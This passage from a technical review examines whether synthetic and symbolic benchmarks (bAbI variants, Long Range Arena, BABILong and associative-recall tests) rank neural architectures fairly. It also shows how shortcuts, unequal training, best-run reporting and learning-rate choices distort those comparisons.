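This explanation works well for task 1, where 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100%. The other two, the base and large versions of SpanBERT (a relative of BERT), scored 57% and 61%, and ten times as much data did not help. Yet the large version comes second on SQuAD. Liu and colleagues ran SpanBERT with different software from the other pretrained approaches, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely than an inability to look up the latest statement about a name.

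Scores on task 2 ranged from 9% to 100%, with many in between, but their order was unrelated to SQuAD's. The two benchmarks rank 88 pairs of approaches in the same order and 93 in the opposite order, with 9 ties, which gives a τ of −0.03. Leaving out SpanBERT raises it only to 0.14. With 100 test questions, a network's score can be off by several points, but that is too little to explain such a wide spread. The small training set does not fully explain the mismatch either, because a ranking based on only 1,000 SQuAD training questions still had a τ of 0.77 with the ranking from the full training set. With 9,000 training questions on task 2, 16 of the 20 approaches scored 100%.

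### Two benchmarks built to agree with SQuAD

Liu and colleagues then tried to find out what a synthetic benchmark needs to rank approaches as SQuAD does. Their first attempt, FuzzySyntheticQA, uses meaningless passages, each made of 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 68,429. The program picks one word as the answer, takes up to ten words around it as the question, and leaves a blank where the answer was. It then alters the question by replacing some words with related ones, shuffling neighbouring words and dropping about a fifth of them. In one example, "draftsmanship 203" in the passage becomes "286 airmanship" in the question. The network only has to find the part of the passage that looks most like the question.

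The rank correlation τ with SQuAD was 0.78 among the ten networks without pretraining, −0.24 among the pretrained ones, and −0.27 across all 20. Liu and colleagues tested whether the lack of real language hurt the pretrained networks by using passages from Wikipedia instead, but τ for the pretrained networks was still −0.19.

Failed training probably accounts for part of this. Four of the ten pretrained networks scored between 0.4% and 0.8%, and guessing one word out of 150 would score 0.67%, so they had learned nothing. One of the four, SpanBERT base, scored 74% on a version of the benchmark whose passages came from a simple grammar. But the best pretrained network scored 54% and the best network without pretraining scored 65%, so there is no sign that pretraining helped even where training worked.

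The second benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, uses facts from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. Each passage lists 50 facts without grammar, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". The question is one of these facts with a part missing. The program can reword the question by using another name for the same thing ("The River City" for Decatur), reversing a relation (*employer* becomes *employee*), or replacing a thing with its category (NASA becomes *space agency*).

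This benchmark ranked both groups much as SQuAD does, with a τ of 0.78 without pretraining, 0.82 with pretraining and 0.86 overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks are better at using relations between words, which FuzzySyntheticQA hardly requires. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only part of it. When they removed the alternative names, every approach scored nearly 100%, so varied names are needed to keep the test hard. Removing the reversed relations and the categories would test the rest. Pretrained networks may also have an advantage because their pretraining text covered many of the people and places, which the program picks from the 10,000 most prominent entries in Wikidata.

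### Old bAbI tasks in new combinations

Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Dyna-bAbI*, tried to repair bAbI itself by rewriting its generator so that researchers can control which events, sentence forms and questions appear together. They train networks on the original tasks and then test them on combinations of those tasks. For example, task 2 has people carrying objects and task 11 has pronouns. In a combined story, Bill might pick up the milk, the next sentence might be "Following that he went to the bedroom", and the question might be where the milk is.

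The table shows accuracy in per cent. STM is a memory-based network that had the best published result on bAbI in March 2022. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more pretraining, and T5 is a pretrained transformer that generates its answers as text. Tamari and colleagues left BiDAF and RoBERTa out of the twelve-task test because some of the test's answers, such as *yes* and *no*, do not appear in the story.

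| Training tasks | Test | EntNet | STM | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Original | 99.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Two | New combinations | 72.0 | 67.6 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Seven | Original | 96.8 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Seven | New combinations | 22.2 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 57.7 | 49.6 |
| Twelve | Original | 96.2 | 99.3 | – | – | 99.5 |
| Twelve | New combinations | 32.0 | 35.7 | – | – | 67.4 |

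All five networks score within about three points of each other on the original seven tasks, but they are up to 35 points apart on new combinations. The order of the top two is uncertain because Tamari and colleagues reported 62.7% for T5 in their 2021 preprint, which would put T5 ahead of RoBERTa.

Some of the errors come from gaps in the training data. When one person hands an object to another, both must be in the same place. In the seven original tasks, handovers occur only in task 5, which never asks where anyone or anything is. On the 567 test questions that depended on a handover, BiDAF, RoBERTa and T5 all scored between 3% and 15%. But on questions that required only a single sentence, BiDAF still scored just 53%, against 93% for RoBERTa. Its near-perfect score on the original tasks evidently depended on the familiar form of the stories.

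Tamari and colleagues also ran the 20 approaches from the earlier study. The rank correlation with SQuAD (τ) was between −0.35 and 0.03 on the original tasks, but 0.78 on the seven-task test with new combinations, where r was 0.92. They take high concurrence as a sign that a synthetic benchmark could have led researchers to the same improvements as SQuAD, and they recommend using new combinations to achieve it.

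Most of this agreement comes from the gap between pretrained networks and the rest. QANet has no score on this test, which leaves 19 approaches and 171 pairs. The test and SQuAD order all 90 pairs of a pretrained and a non-pretrained network the same way, but τ is 0.64 among the ten pretrained networks and 0.39 among the other nine. The value of r is also weak evidence that the rankings agree within each group, because a benchmark that gave every pretrained network one score and every other network a lower one would have an r of 0.95 with SQuAD. The new test is much better than the original bAbI at showing that pretraining helps, but there is little evidence that it ranks architectures as SQuAD does.

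### Pretraining or specialised design

Tamari and colleagues conclude from the seven-task results that pretraining matters much more than specialised architecture. They also question whether networks designed for relational reasoning, such as STM, work as intended.

The two-task test complicates this. BiDAF, a general-purpose reading network without pretraining, scored 97.2% there. Two others of this kind, BiDAF++ and FusionNet, scored 99.5%, higher than eight of the ten pretrained networks. EntNet and STM, which were designed for bAbI, scored 25 to 30 points below BiDAF. Pretraining cannot explain that gap, since none of these networks had it. Careless training of EntNet and STM is not an obvious explanation either, because Tamari and colleagues kept the best of ten runs for both. Design evidently can matter a great deal, then, though part of the gap may come from how the networks answer,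 since BiDAF only has to point to words in the story.

The seven-task test favours pretraining more clearly, but the weakest pretrained network, BERT, scored only slightly higher (47.6%) than the strongest network without pretraining, BiDAF++ (44.2%). Scores among the pretrained networks ranged up to 80.0%, so size and type of pretraining made a larger difference than this 3.4-point gap.

All the pretrained networks in this comparison are transformers, so the effects of pretraining and architecture also can't be separated. Training a transformer from scratch would separate them. QANet is the closest to such a network, because it uses attention in a similar way and has no pretraining. It scored only 67.7% on the two-task test, which suggests that this kind of design is not enough by itself, but one network is weak evidence.

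Changing the training data had a larger effect than either. Tamari and colleagues took the original stories and added questions about where people and objects were, which tripled the number of training questions to 190,000. T5's accuracy on the seven-task test rose from 49.6% to 71.6%. They call this improvement marginal, which fits the preprint's figure of 62.7% better than the published one. They then generated 17,000 more varied questions, with a more even mix of those that need one sentence and those that need several, and still held some combinations back for the test. After training on these, T5 scored 95.8%. This 46-point gain over the original training data is larger than the 27-point gap between T5 and EntNet on that data.

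In another experiment, Tamari and colleagues trained T5 on the original tasks and then on some examples like those in the test. With 500 examples for each type of question, T5 scored above 90%. They tried these changes only on T5, so it is unknown whether EntNet or STM would have improved as much.

T5 scored 84.8% on the twelve-task test but still used shortcuts, despite its varied training data. Tamari and colleagues took 446 questions of the form *Is John in the kitchen?* whose answer was yes, and asked them again in the form *Where is John?* T5 answered 48% correctly in the first form and 79% in the second. It also answered "maybe" to a yes-or-no question whenever the story gave each of two people's locations only as a choice between two places, even if other sentences showed where they were. In one story, John is in the bedroom or the kitchen, Daniel is in the school or the bedroom, and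 Daniel takes a football that John has just dropped, so both must be in the bedroom. In the training data, "maybe" was usually the right answer when the story gave a person's location as a choice between two places.

### Rankings of current language models

Liu and colleagues trained every approach on each benchmark before testing it there. Researchers usually test current language models as released, and the rankings then agree less across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after each model had the same extra training on each benchmark. The extra training reduces differences in how well earlier training had prepared the models for a benchmark.

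Agreement also depends on which models researchers compare. Perlitz and colleagues found lower agreement among models of similar rank than among a random selection. This matters when comparing architectures, because a new design usually competes with close rivals. Scoring rules can also affect the order. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that test how well models rate the severity of software flaws. The benchmarks ranked the same ten models quite differently, with a τ of 0.29, and had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers.

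Designers of generated benchmarks still use agreement with an established ranking as evidence of quality. *YourBench* (2025) describes a program that generated new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Average scores on the new and old versions ranked the models in the same order, but for individual subjects the correlation between the scores was only 0.38. Agreement can also depend on which model writes the questions. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the rank correlation between generated and human-written tests was 0.92 when one model wrote the questions and 0.74 when another did.

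### Whether agreement with SQuAD shows validity

Psychologists expect two tests of the same ability to agree, which they call convergent validity. Agreement with an established test is useful evidence only if that test measures the ability in question, and SQuAD has shortcuts of its own. Its question writers had the passage in front of them, so, as Liu and colleagues note, the questions share many words with the sentences that answer them. Lai and colleagues could build their shortcut questions from SQuAD for much the same reason.

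FuzzySyntheticQA tests only approximate word matching, in meaningless passages. Yet for the ten networks without pretraining, its τ of 0.78 with SQuAD equals that of QAMR and is higher than that of the other four human-written benchmarks. SQuAD may have ranked these networks mostly by how well they matched words. Alternatively, word matching may be a real part of reading, and networks that do it well may also do other things well. Concurrence cannot distinguish these explanations, because networks are trained on each benchmark before being tested on it, and two benchmarks with the same shortcut can rank networks similarly for that reason alone.

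High concurrence also does not show which skill a benchmark measures. DROP was designed to test arithmetic and HotpotQA to test multi-step reasoning, yet both agree fairly well with SQuAD. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after the extra training. A new benchmark may therefore agree with an old one simply because stronger models do better on both.

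Low concurrence is also hard to interpret. A benchmark that tests something SQuAD does not require should rank architectures differently, and Perlitz and colleagues point out that designers who want to measure a new ability cite such differences as support for their benchmark. bAbI's designers wanted to test separate skills, so its low correlation with SQuAD is not in itself a fault. The stronger evidence against bAbI is that many networks reach 100% on the original tasks but fail when the same elements appear in new combinations.

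A more informative comparison would use a version of SQuAD without shortcuts, which Lai and colleagues' paired questions would allow for two known ones. Researchers could train the 20 approaches on the challenging versions, rank them, and check whether a synthetic benchmark's ranking is closer to that ranking or to the one from the shortcut versions. If it were closer to the shortcut ranking, high concurrence with SQuAD would be a reason to distrust the benchmark.

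## Unequal training mistaken for differences of architecture

A ranking of architectures can be wrong even when the test has no shortcut. If one network trains on more examples, with extra labels or with better-chosen settings, its higher score may come from those advantages rather than its design. Researchers can check for this by retraining the networks under equal conditions and keeping the test unchanged, whereas they expose shortcuts by changing the test. Le and colleagues suspected that a difference in tuning explained the conflicting false-belief results, and the choice of learning rate similarly distorts comparisons on recall tests. The effects are easiest to measure on bAbI, the Long Range Arena suite and BABILong.

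### Examples, labels and joint training on bAbI

Published bAbI scores differ in how many examples the networks were trained on, whether the training data marked the sentences needed for the answer, whether one network was trained on all 20 tasks or a separate one on each, and whether the score is from the best run or an average over runs. Each of these differences can change how the networks rank.

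In Henaff and colleagues' results, the EntNet failed more tasks than the memory network when trained on 1,000 examples per task, but fewer when trained on 10,000. Weston and colleagues' extended memory network needed only 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy on tasks 15 and 16, between 250 and 1,000 on most others, 5,000 on lists and 10,000 on counting. The number of tasks a network passes after 1,000 examples per task therefore partly measures how quickly it learns.

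Networks can also differ in the labels they are trained with. With 1,000 examples per task, the LSTM averaged 49%, the original memory network 75% and the best extended versions 93%. Only the memory networks had labels for the supporting sentences, so the 26-point gap between the LSTM and the original memory network reflects supervision as well as design. Weston and colleagues acknowledge that this supervision is far stronger than is usually realistic, and suggest judging networks with and without it in separate tracks. The 18-point gap between the original and extended memory networks is much better evidence about design, because both had the same labels and data. For instance, letting the network choose how many sentences to look up raised its score on task 3, which needs three facts, from 20% to 100%.

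Training the extended memory network on all 20 tasks at once lowered its average score by only a point, although its score on task 4 fell from 100% to 80%. Joint training lowered the EntNet's scores far more.

### Best runs and average runs

The differentiable neural computer (DNC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2016, has a controller that learns to write to and read from a separate memory. In *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018) found that identical DNCs could succeed or fail on a bAbI task depending only on their random starting weights. They built a more robust version and compared it with published results, including those of a sparse DNC, which updates only part of its memory at each step. Except in the last column, the networks in the table trained jointly on the larger bAbI set. The ± figures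 are standard deviations across runs.

| Network | Average error, joint training (%) | Best run, joint training (%) | Best result, separate training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | 16.7 ± 7.6 | 3.8 | – |
| EntNet | 9.7 ± 2.6 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Sparse DNC | 6.4 ± 2.5 | 2.9 | – |
| Robust DNC | 6.3 ± 2.7 | 3.6 | – |
| Robust DNC, bidirectional | 3.2 ± 0.5 | 2.8 | – |

The EntNet beats the DNC by seven points on average across runs, but its best run is almost four points worse than the DNC's best. The EntNet would rank first in the table if its result from separate training were compared with the other models' results from joint training.

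Reporting the best run favours networks whose results vary more between runs, and the advantage grows with the number of runs. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is typically 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of twenty is 1.87 better. With the averages and spreads above, the best of five would put the EntNet ahead, with an error of about 6.7% against 7.9% for the DNC. The best of twenty runs of the same two networks would put the DNC ahead, at 2.5% against 4.8%.

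The DNC's average error is also a poor guide to what its design can do. Its mean error on task 1 was 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, but its best run made no mistakes. The average mostly reflects how often training fails. That is a real weakness in practice, but it doesn't mean the architecture is unable to track a person's location, as task 1 requires.

### A training fix worth eight points

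Franke and colleagues traced many of the failures to a direct connection from the DNC's controller to its output. Early in training the memory returns mostly noise, so the network can learn to answer through the direct connection and never learn to use the memory. They added bypass dropout, which randomly switches off parts of that connection during training. They also rescaled the signals inside the network and removed the part of the memory that records the order of writes, which the DNC hardly used on bAbI.

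| Version of the DNC | Average error (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.7 ± 7.6 |
| Smaller memory unit | 17.6 ± 1.6 |
| Smaller memory unit, rescaling | 13.6 ± 3.3 |
| Smaller memory unit, bypass dropout | 9.7 ± 2.9 |
| Smaller memory unit, both | 6.3 ± 2.7 |

Bypass dropout alone cut the DNC's average error from 17.6% to 9.7%, the same as the EntNet's average. It operates only during training, so the finished network has the same layers and connections as before. The seven-point gap between the DNC and the EntNet is no larger than the effect of this one change in training, so it would be rash to credit the gap to the EntNet's slots.

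The bidirectional version does show a benefit of design. It has about as many parameters as the robust DNC and is trained the same way, but a second controller reads the input backwards, so the network has information about the question while it processes the story. On path finding (task 19), the robust DNC's average error was 43.3%, with a spread of 36.7 points, while the bidirectional version solved the task in every run. Each model was run only five times, but the difference is large.

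Task 16 shows how an artefact in the data and a difference in training can combine. The network has to infer an animal's colour from another animal of the same kind. In 3,449 of 9,000 training stories, the right answer is the colour mentioned most often. In another 1,370, picking between the most common colours gives a 50% chance of being right. A network that only counts colours would therefore get 46% right even if it failed on all the other stories. Franke and colleagues assume that it would be right on a quarter of those, which would bring the total to 58%.

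The jointly trained networks in their comparison averaged 46% to 48% on this task. So did Kaushik and Lipton's network without the question, which is consistent with the shortcut, because counting colours doesn't require the question. The EntNet trained on task 16 alone had an error of 0.2%, so it evidently relied on the shortcut only under joint training. When Franke and colleagues trained the bidirectional network first on stories in which every animal and colour was different, and then on the original ones, it made no errors on the task. Its overall error fell from 3.2% to 0.4%, almost entirely because of this task.

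### Transformers on Long Range Arena

*Long Range Arena* (2020) introduced six tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 elements, to compare transformer variants designed for long inputs. Programs generate the data for three of them. In ListOps, the network evaluates nested operations on digits, such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]], whose answer is 5. In Pathfinder, it decides whether a dashed line connects two dots in a picture that it receives one pixel at a time. PathX is the same task with 16 times as many pixels. The other three tasks use real data: film reviews read character by character, pairs of research papers that may or may not cite each other, and small greyscale photographs.

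The designers wanted simple comparisons, so they excluded pretraining and avoided data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. Under these rules the original transformer averaged 53.7%. S4, a state space model published the following year, averaged 86.1%. The 32-point gap encouraged researchers to develop new architectures for long inputs.

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, argued that most of this gap came from the rules. They first trained each network, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of the task's own training inputs or to predict the next element, and then trained it on the task as usual. This is called self-pretraining, and it adds no outside data.

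| Network | From scratch, average (%) | After self-pretraining, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 53.7 | 81.8 |
| Larger transformer with rotary positions | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| S4 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

Rotary positions encode word order so that the match between two elements depends on the distance between them. The averages leave out an even longer version of PathX and count a failure on PathX itself as 50%, the score for guessing.

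The first row is the clearest evidence, because Amos and colleagues kept the original network's size and settings, except for how it combines its final outputs into one answer. Self-pretraining raised its score by 28 points, so the original result greatly understated what this transformer can learn.

Amos and colleagues also changed the network in the second row. Before any pretraining, the larger transformer with rotary positions had already closed about 21 of the 32 points between the original transformer and S4. They describe the final performance as competitive "without any architectural modifications", which is a little generous, since the way a transformer encodes position is part of its design. They also give one score per task without the spread between runs, so the pretrained transformer's 0.1-point lead over S4 trained from scratch is not evidence that it is better. When both models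 had the same pretraining, the transformer was ahead on ListOps and the two text tasks, and S4 was ahead on the three picture tasks.

### Equal training time

Self-pretraining takes extra computation, and a longer ordinary training run might have worked just as well. Amos and colleagues tested this on the photographs and film reviews by fixing the total number of passes through the training data and dividing those passes between pretraining and ordinary training.

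| Share of passes for pretraining | Photographs, transformer (%) | Photographs, S4 (%) | Reviews, transformer (%) | Reviews, S4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 87.8 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| 40% | 85.0 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| 60% | 84.3 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 88.9 |

Extra training time doesn't explain the gains on photographs, where S4's lead shrank from 13 points to about three, or on reviews, where the transformer overtook it. The check for this doesn't cover ListOps, paper retrieval or the two path tasks. For PathX, Amos and colleagues report only that a transformer trained from scratch for two days could not get above 52% on its own training data, while one day of pretraining and one of ordinary training took it to at least 78%. But their main results include a transformer that reached 84.7% on PathX from scratch, so the two-day run may have been too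 short or too small.

### Differences that remained after pretraining

Some of S4's advantages remained after equal pretraining. On photographs, S4 led the transformer by nine points when both networks had about 100,000 parameters and by two when they had 10 million. If this holds on other tasks, S4 makes better use of a small number of parameters. The longest version of PathX has 65,536 pixels, too many for Amos and colleagues to run the transformer. S4 scored 67.8% on it when trained from scratch and 87.1% after pretraining.

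Speech is another exception. In a test of recognising single spoken words from raw audio, when both networks processed the audio only forwards, S4 led the transformer by 9.1 points before pretraining and 9.0 after it. When they processed it in both directions, pretraining cut the lead from 9.2 points to 5.0. Amos and colleagues say that pretraining substantially narrowed the gap on this task, but it did so only for the networks that worked in both directions.

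They also tested whether S4 needs its elaborate design, which starts the network off with a memory that fades slowly. When both were trained from scratch, a much simpler recurrent network averaged 77.3% on four of the Long Range Arena tasks, and S4 averaged 82.9%. After pretraining, the simpler network averaged 83.4% and S4 84.5%. Much of S4's advantage seems to come from a good starting point, which pretraining can also supply.

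S4's original score still reflects a real and useful advantage, because S4 learned the tasks from limited labelled data alone and the transformer could not. The advantage is in learning from little data, though many researchers had read the scores as evidence about handling long-range connections.

### Tasks that need only nearby information

A separate question is whether Long Range Arena tests long-range connections at all. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, trained convolutional networks that can combine only nearby elements. With a window of five, each layer combines an element with its two neighbours on either side, so four layers reach eight characters each way. The table compares networks with two window sizes against MEGA, which mixes attention with moving averages and had the best published results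 at the time.

| Task | Window of 5 (%) | Window of 61 (%) | MEGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 89.0 | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| Paper retrieval | 90.3 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| Photographs | 46.6 | 83.6 | 90.4 |
| ListOps | 45.2 | 52.7 | 63.1 |
| Pathfinder | 51.8 | 72.3 | 96.0 |

The two text tasks evidently need almost no long-range information. A network can judge a review of thousands of characters nearly as well as MEGA by recognising words and short phrases and combining the evidence from them. On Pathfinder, where guessing scores 50%, the larger window of 61 achieves less than half of MEGA's improvement over chance, so Miralles-González and colleagues are wrong to say that it comes fairly close to the best results on every task.

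They then improved the transformer's training without a separate pretraining phase. They altered the photographs, shuffled the numbers within ListOps operations, added easier Pathfinder pictures, and trained the network to fill in hidden characters while it learned the text tasks. With these changes, the transformer with rotary positions averaged 85.7% over the five tasks in the table, up from 65.0% without them and close to MEGA's published 86.3%. The same changes did not improve MEGA and improved S4 very little, which suggests that those networks already had what they needed to learn these tasks.

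Design still mattered under the improved training. A transformer that had to learn its own position codes averaged 69.5%, 16 points below the one with rotary positions. This fits with *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2023), which narrowed the gap by making attention smoother and more local, without adding trainable parameters. It is odd that a preference for nearby elements helps so much on a test of distant ones, unless the tasks depend heavily on nearby elements.

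### Two ways to guess on ListOps

ListOps also has a shortcut in its answers. The minimum of a long list of digits is usually 0, the maximum is usually 9 and the median is often 4. Miralles-González and colleagues calculate that always answering 0, or always 9, scores about 17%. Answering 0, 9 or 4 according to the outermost operation scores about 36%.

Those two numbers account for most of the differences between the early transformer variants. Of the eight whose scores Amos and colleagues list, three scored between 15.8% and 18.0% on ListOps, and five between 35.6% and 37.3%. The networks apparently differed in which guessing rule they had learned, and none had learned to evaluate the expressions. Even a later transformer that scored about 63% still guessed whenever the outermost operation was a sum.

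*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) recalculated the top three of eleven transformer variants for different selections of tasks. BigBird ranked first on all the tasks together but fell to third when ListOps was left out. The Performer, which had scored 18.0% on ListOps, rose from outside the top three to second.

Researchers still use the suite. *WaveSSM* (2026) reports that a new state space model beat S4 on four of the six tasks: ListOps, film reviews, paper retrieval and photographs. These are the tasks on which a window of 61 came closest to MEGA. Some versions of the new model failed on Pathfinder, and none could run on PathX. An ordinary choice of settings can also change a single architecture's scores considerably. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026), S4 scored 85.3% on Pathfinder with two layers and 96.7% with eight, using the same number of parameters. The number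 of layers made almost no difference on paper retrieval. A comparison between a new design with eight layers and a baseline with two could therefore show an 11-point gain on Pathfinder from depth alone.

### Small trained networks against large prompted ones

*In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) uses BABILong, which scatters bAbI's sentences through old books, to compare GPT-4 with a version of GPT-2 that has a recurrent memory. GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019 with 137 million parameters. The version with memory reads the text in segments of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes 16 memory vectors from each segment to the next.

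GPT-4 got worse as the text grew towards the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. The small network did far better and kept working on texts of up to 11 million tokens, more than 600 times as long as those it was trained on. Kuratov and colleagues credited the memory mechanism and subtitled their paper *Recurrent Memory Finds What LLMs Miss*.

But the two models were prepared very differently. Kuratov and colleagues trained a separate copy of the small network on each task, with 10,000 examples, starting with short texts and gradually lengthening them. They gave GPT-4 only a prompt, and tested it on just 25 questions for each combination of task and length, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 10 points. They also trained GPT-3.5 on the simplest task, which improved its results on long texts, but with only 100 examples.

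The fuller study, *BABILong*, better tests whether memory or training made the difference. It trained GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, both ordinary transformers, on 1,000 examples of the simplest task. Their scores rose sharply and then varied little with length, up to the limit each model could accept. Much of the earlier decline with length had therefore come from a lack of training on the task. The two transformers still scored below the small recurrent networks, but those networks had trained on ten times as many examples.

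Length does not explain all of the prompted models' errors. Even with no book text, the median model scored 99% on the first task but 64% on the second and 38% on the third. The study's main comparison averages the first five tasks, so these errors lower the models' scores at every length.

The comparisons among the small trained networks are fairer. Mamba, with 130 million parameters, and two versions of GPT-2 with recurrent memory did equally well on the first task. Mamba did better on the third, where a story can contain up to 320 facts. It became extremely slow beyond 128,000 tokens, which the researchers attribute to its software, while the better of the two memory versions handled 50 million. Recurrent memory has an advantage on long texts because its computation grows only in proportion to their length. GPT-3.5 could accept at most 16,000 tokens, and Mistral-7B 32,000.

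### Finding template sentences among old prose

Extreme length may make BABILong look harder than it is for a trained network. The researchers acknowledge that bAbI's vocabulary is so small that a trained network can quickly learn which words distinguish its sentences from the books. Once the network has learned to ignore the book text, a task 1 story of 10 million tokens leaves it with at most ten relevant sentences, which amount to the original bAbI task. Adding more book text then mainly tests whether the network mistakes a sentence from a novel for one of the task's facts.

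Kuratov and colleagues' observations of the small network's memory fit this explanation. The memory stayed close to its starting state while the network processed book text and changed visibly when it reached a bAbI sentence. The researchers took this as evidence that the network had learned to detect and store important facts. But it may have learned only to detect bAbI sentences, since the important facts and the bAbI sentences were the same in training.

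*BABILong* says that the irrelevant bAbI sentences in each story partly reduce the problem, because they use the same words as the relevant ones. Those sentences stop a network from answering with the first place name it finds, but they don't make the story any harder to separate from the book. A stronger test would train the network on the current version and then give it stories with new names, places and sentence forms. Another would hide the stories among thousands of template sentences about other people. If accuracy stayed high, the case for a general long-range memory would be much better.

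A prompted model has to work out from a few examples which sentences matter, so the templates give it less of an advantage. The finding that popular language models effectively use only 10–20% of their context comes from models released by 2024, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and is weak evidence about those of late 2026. Newer prompted scores would not settle which architecture is better unless the competing designs had the same training. Allen-Zhu's 2026 study comes closer to such a comparison because it trains its models under matched conditions before scoring them on BABILong.

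## Recall, copying and state-tracking tests of sequence models

BABILong hides English sentences in English prose. Researchers who design alternatives to the transformer often use simpler tests made only of strings of symbols. These tests leave a network little vocabulary or grammar to exploit, but differences in training can still distort the rankings of architectures.

### Three kinds of test

In associative recall, the network reads pairs of symbols, then a single symbol, and must give that symbol's partner. *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2024) gives the example input "c 2 a 5 d 1 b 4 a", for which the answer is 5. This is a minimal form of question answering, with the pairs as the story and the last *a* as the question. It is simpler than bAbI's first task because each letter has only one partner, so the network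 doesn't have to find the latest of several statements. The pairs change from one sequence to the next, so memorising them in training doesn't help. Many studies ask several questions per sequence, which makes the task harder.

In copying tests, the network must reproduce a whole string after a marker. In state-tracking tests, it must keep a running result. In the parity version, the result is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation version, each symbol rearranges a few items, and the network reports where they end up. The order of the symbols matters, because swapping the first two items of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB. Changing any one symbol changes the final answer, so a network cannot succeed by looking up one earlier symbol.

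State space models and other recurrent networks save computation by compressing the past into a fixed-size state, and their designers mainly want to know how well that state works. Recall and copying tests check whether the compression loses something the network needs later, and state-tracking tests check whether the network updates its state correctly. Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) add in *Retrievit* that such tests remove meaning from the input, so knowledge stored in the network's weights cannot help.

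### The link to language modelling

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, write that recall and copying correlate highly with language-modelling performance. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, write that recall predicts much of the gap between attention and more efficient alternatives. Both claims rely on earlier work, chiefly a 2023 study by Simran Arora and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation. Okpekpe and Orvieto call a check on real language modelling a critical next step.

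A more direct check of state tracking gave mixed results. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) tested Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that stores values under keys and removes the old value when it writes a new one. In a variant called Gated DeltaNet[−1,1], an update can also reverse the sign of stored information. This suits parity, where each 1 flips the answer, and the variant scored 1.000 on that task, compared with 0.060 for the ordinary version.

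This ability did not help with code. The researchers combined each design with a few attention layers, trained the resulting 400-million-parameter language models on code, and gave them 64 attempts at each problem in a programming test. After 20 billion tokens of training, the ordinary version solved 10.7% of the problems and the variant 9.4%. After 100 billion, the figures were 14.9% and 13.1%. But in forecasting time series, the variant had lower errors at all five model sizes. A parity score may therefore help predict performance on some kinds of data but not others.

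### A narrow band of learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a network's weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained networks on recall and copying at many learning rates, in over 3,000 runs. In their hardest recall setting, each sequence had 512 symbols and 64 pairs. Two-layer transformers solved recall over a wide range of rates. Mamba, the state space model of Gu and Dao, scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow band. Hyena, a network based on long convolutions, showed the same pattern.

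The 2023 study used a coarser set of learning rates, which could miss this band. With a finer search, Mamba solved recall on sequences much longer than the width of its layers, where it had previously seemed to fail. Hyena improved too, but small versions still trailed the transformer. A researcher who tries only a few widely spaced learning rates can therefore wrongly conclude that a network is incapable of the task, and this error will usually favour the transformer.

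Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and state space models differ mainly in how well they train, not in what they can express. That seems right for Mamba at these lengths. However, not all recurrent networks need a learning rate within a narrow band. DeltaNet, an earlier relative of Gated DeltaNet, tolerated as wide a range as the transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that this is because Mamba's state fades at each step, which weakens the training signal from distant symbols, while DeltaNet's state need not fade. The narrow band is also a practical problem for researchers who have to find it, particularly with a large model that they can afford to train only once.

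Depth can reverse the ranking. With one layer, Mamba scored 99% on recall and the transformer 2%. The transformer recalled about one pair per sequence on average at every length, as it would by answering each question with a random value from the same sequence. A transformer normally needs two layers for this task, as it would for bAbI's first task. One layer links each value to its key, and the other looks up the key in the question. Adding a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring symbols, raised the one-layer transformer to 99%, presumably because the convolution linked each value to its key.

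Equal parameter counts do not guarantee a fair comparison. On a copying test, a transformer with 150 million parameters scored 100%. A Mamba model of the same size scored 16% with 24 layers, but 100% with 12 wider layers.

### Recall with equal state size

Boesch and Wee held the size of the state constant at 1,024 numbers and changed one component at a time. Their networks had only about 29,000 parameters and had to recall 32 pairs. Adding a short convolution made the largest difference, raising the recall score of Gated DeltaNet from 0.518 to 0.983 and that of their version of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, from 0.151 to 0.592. Comparing a Mamba that has this component with a rival that lacks it is therefore weak evidence about their ways of updating the state.

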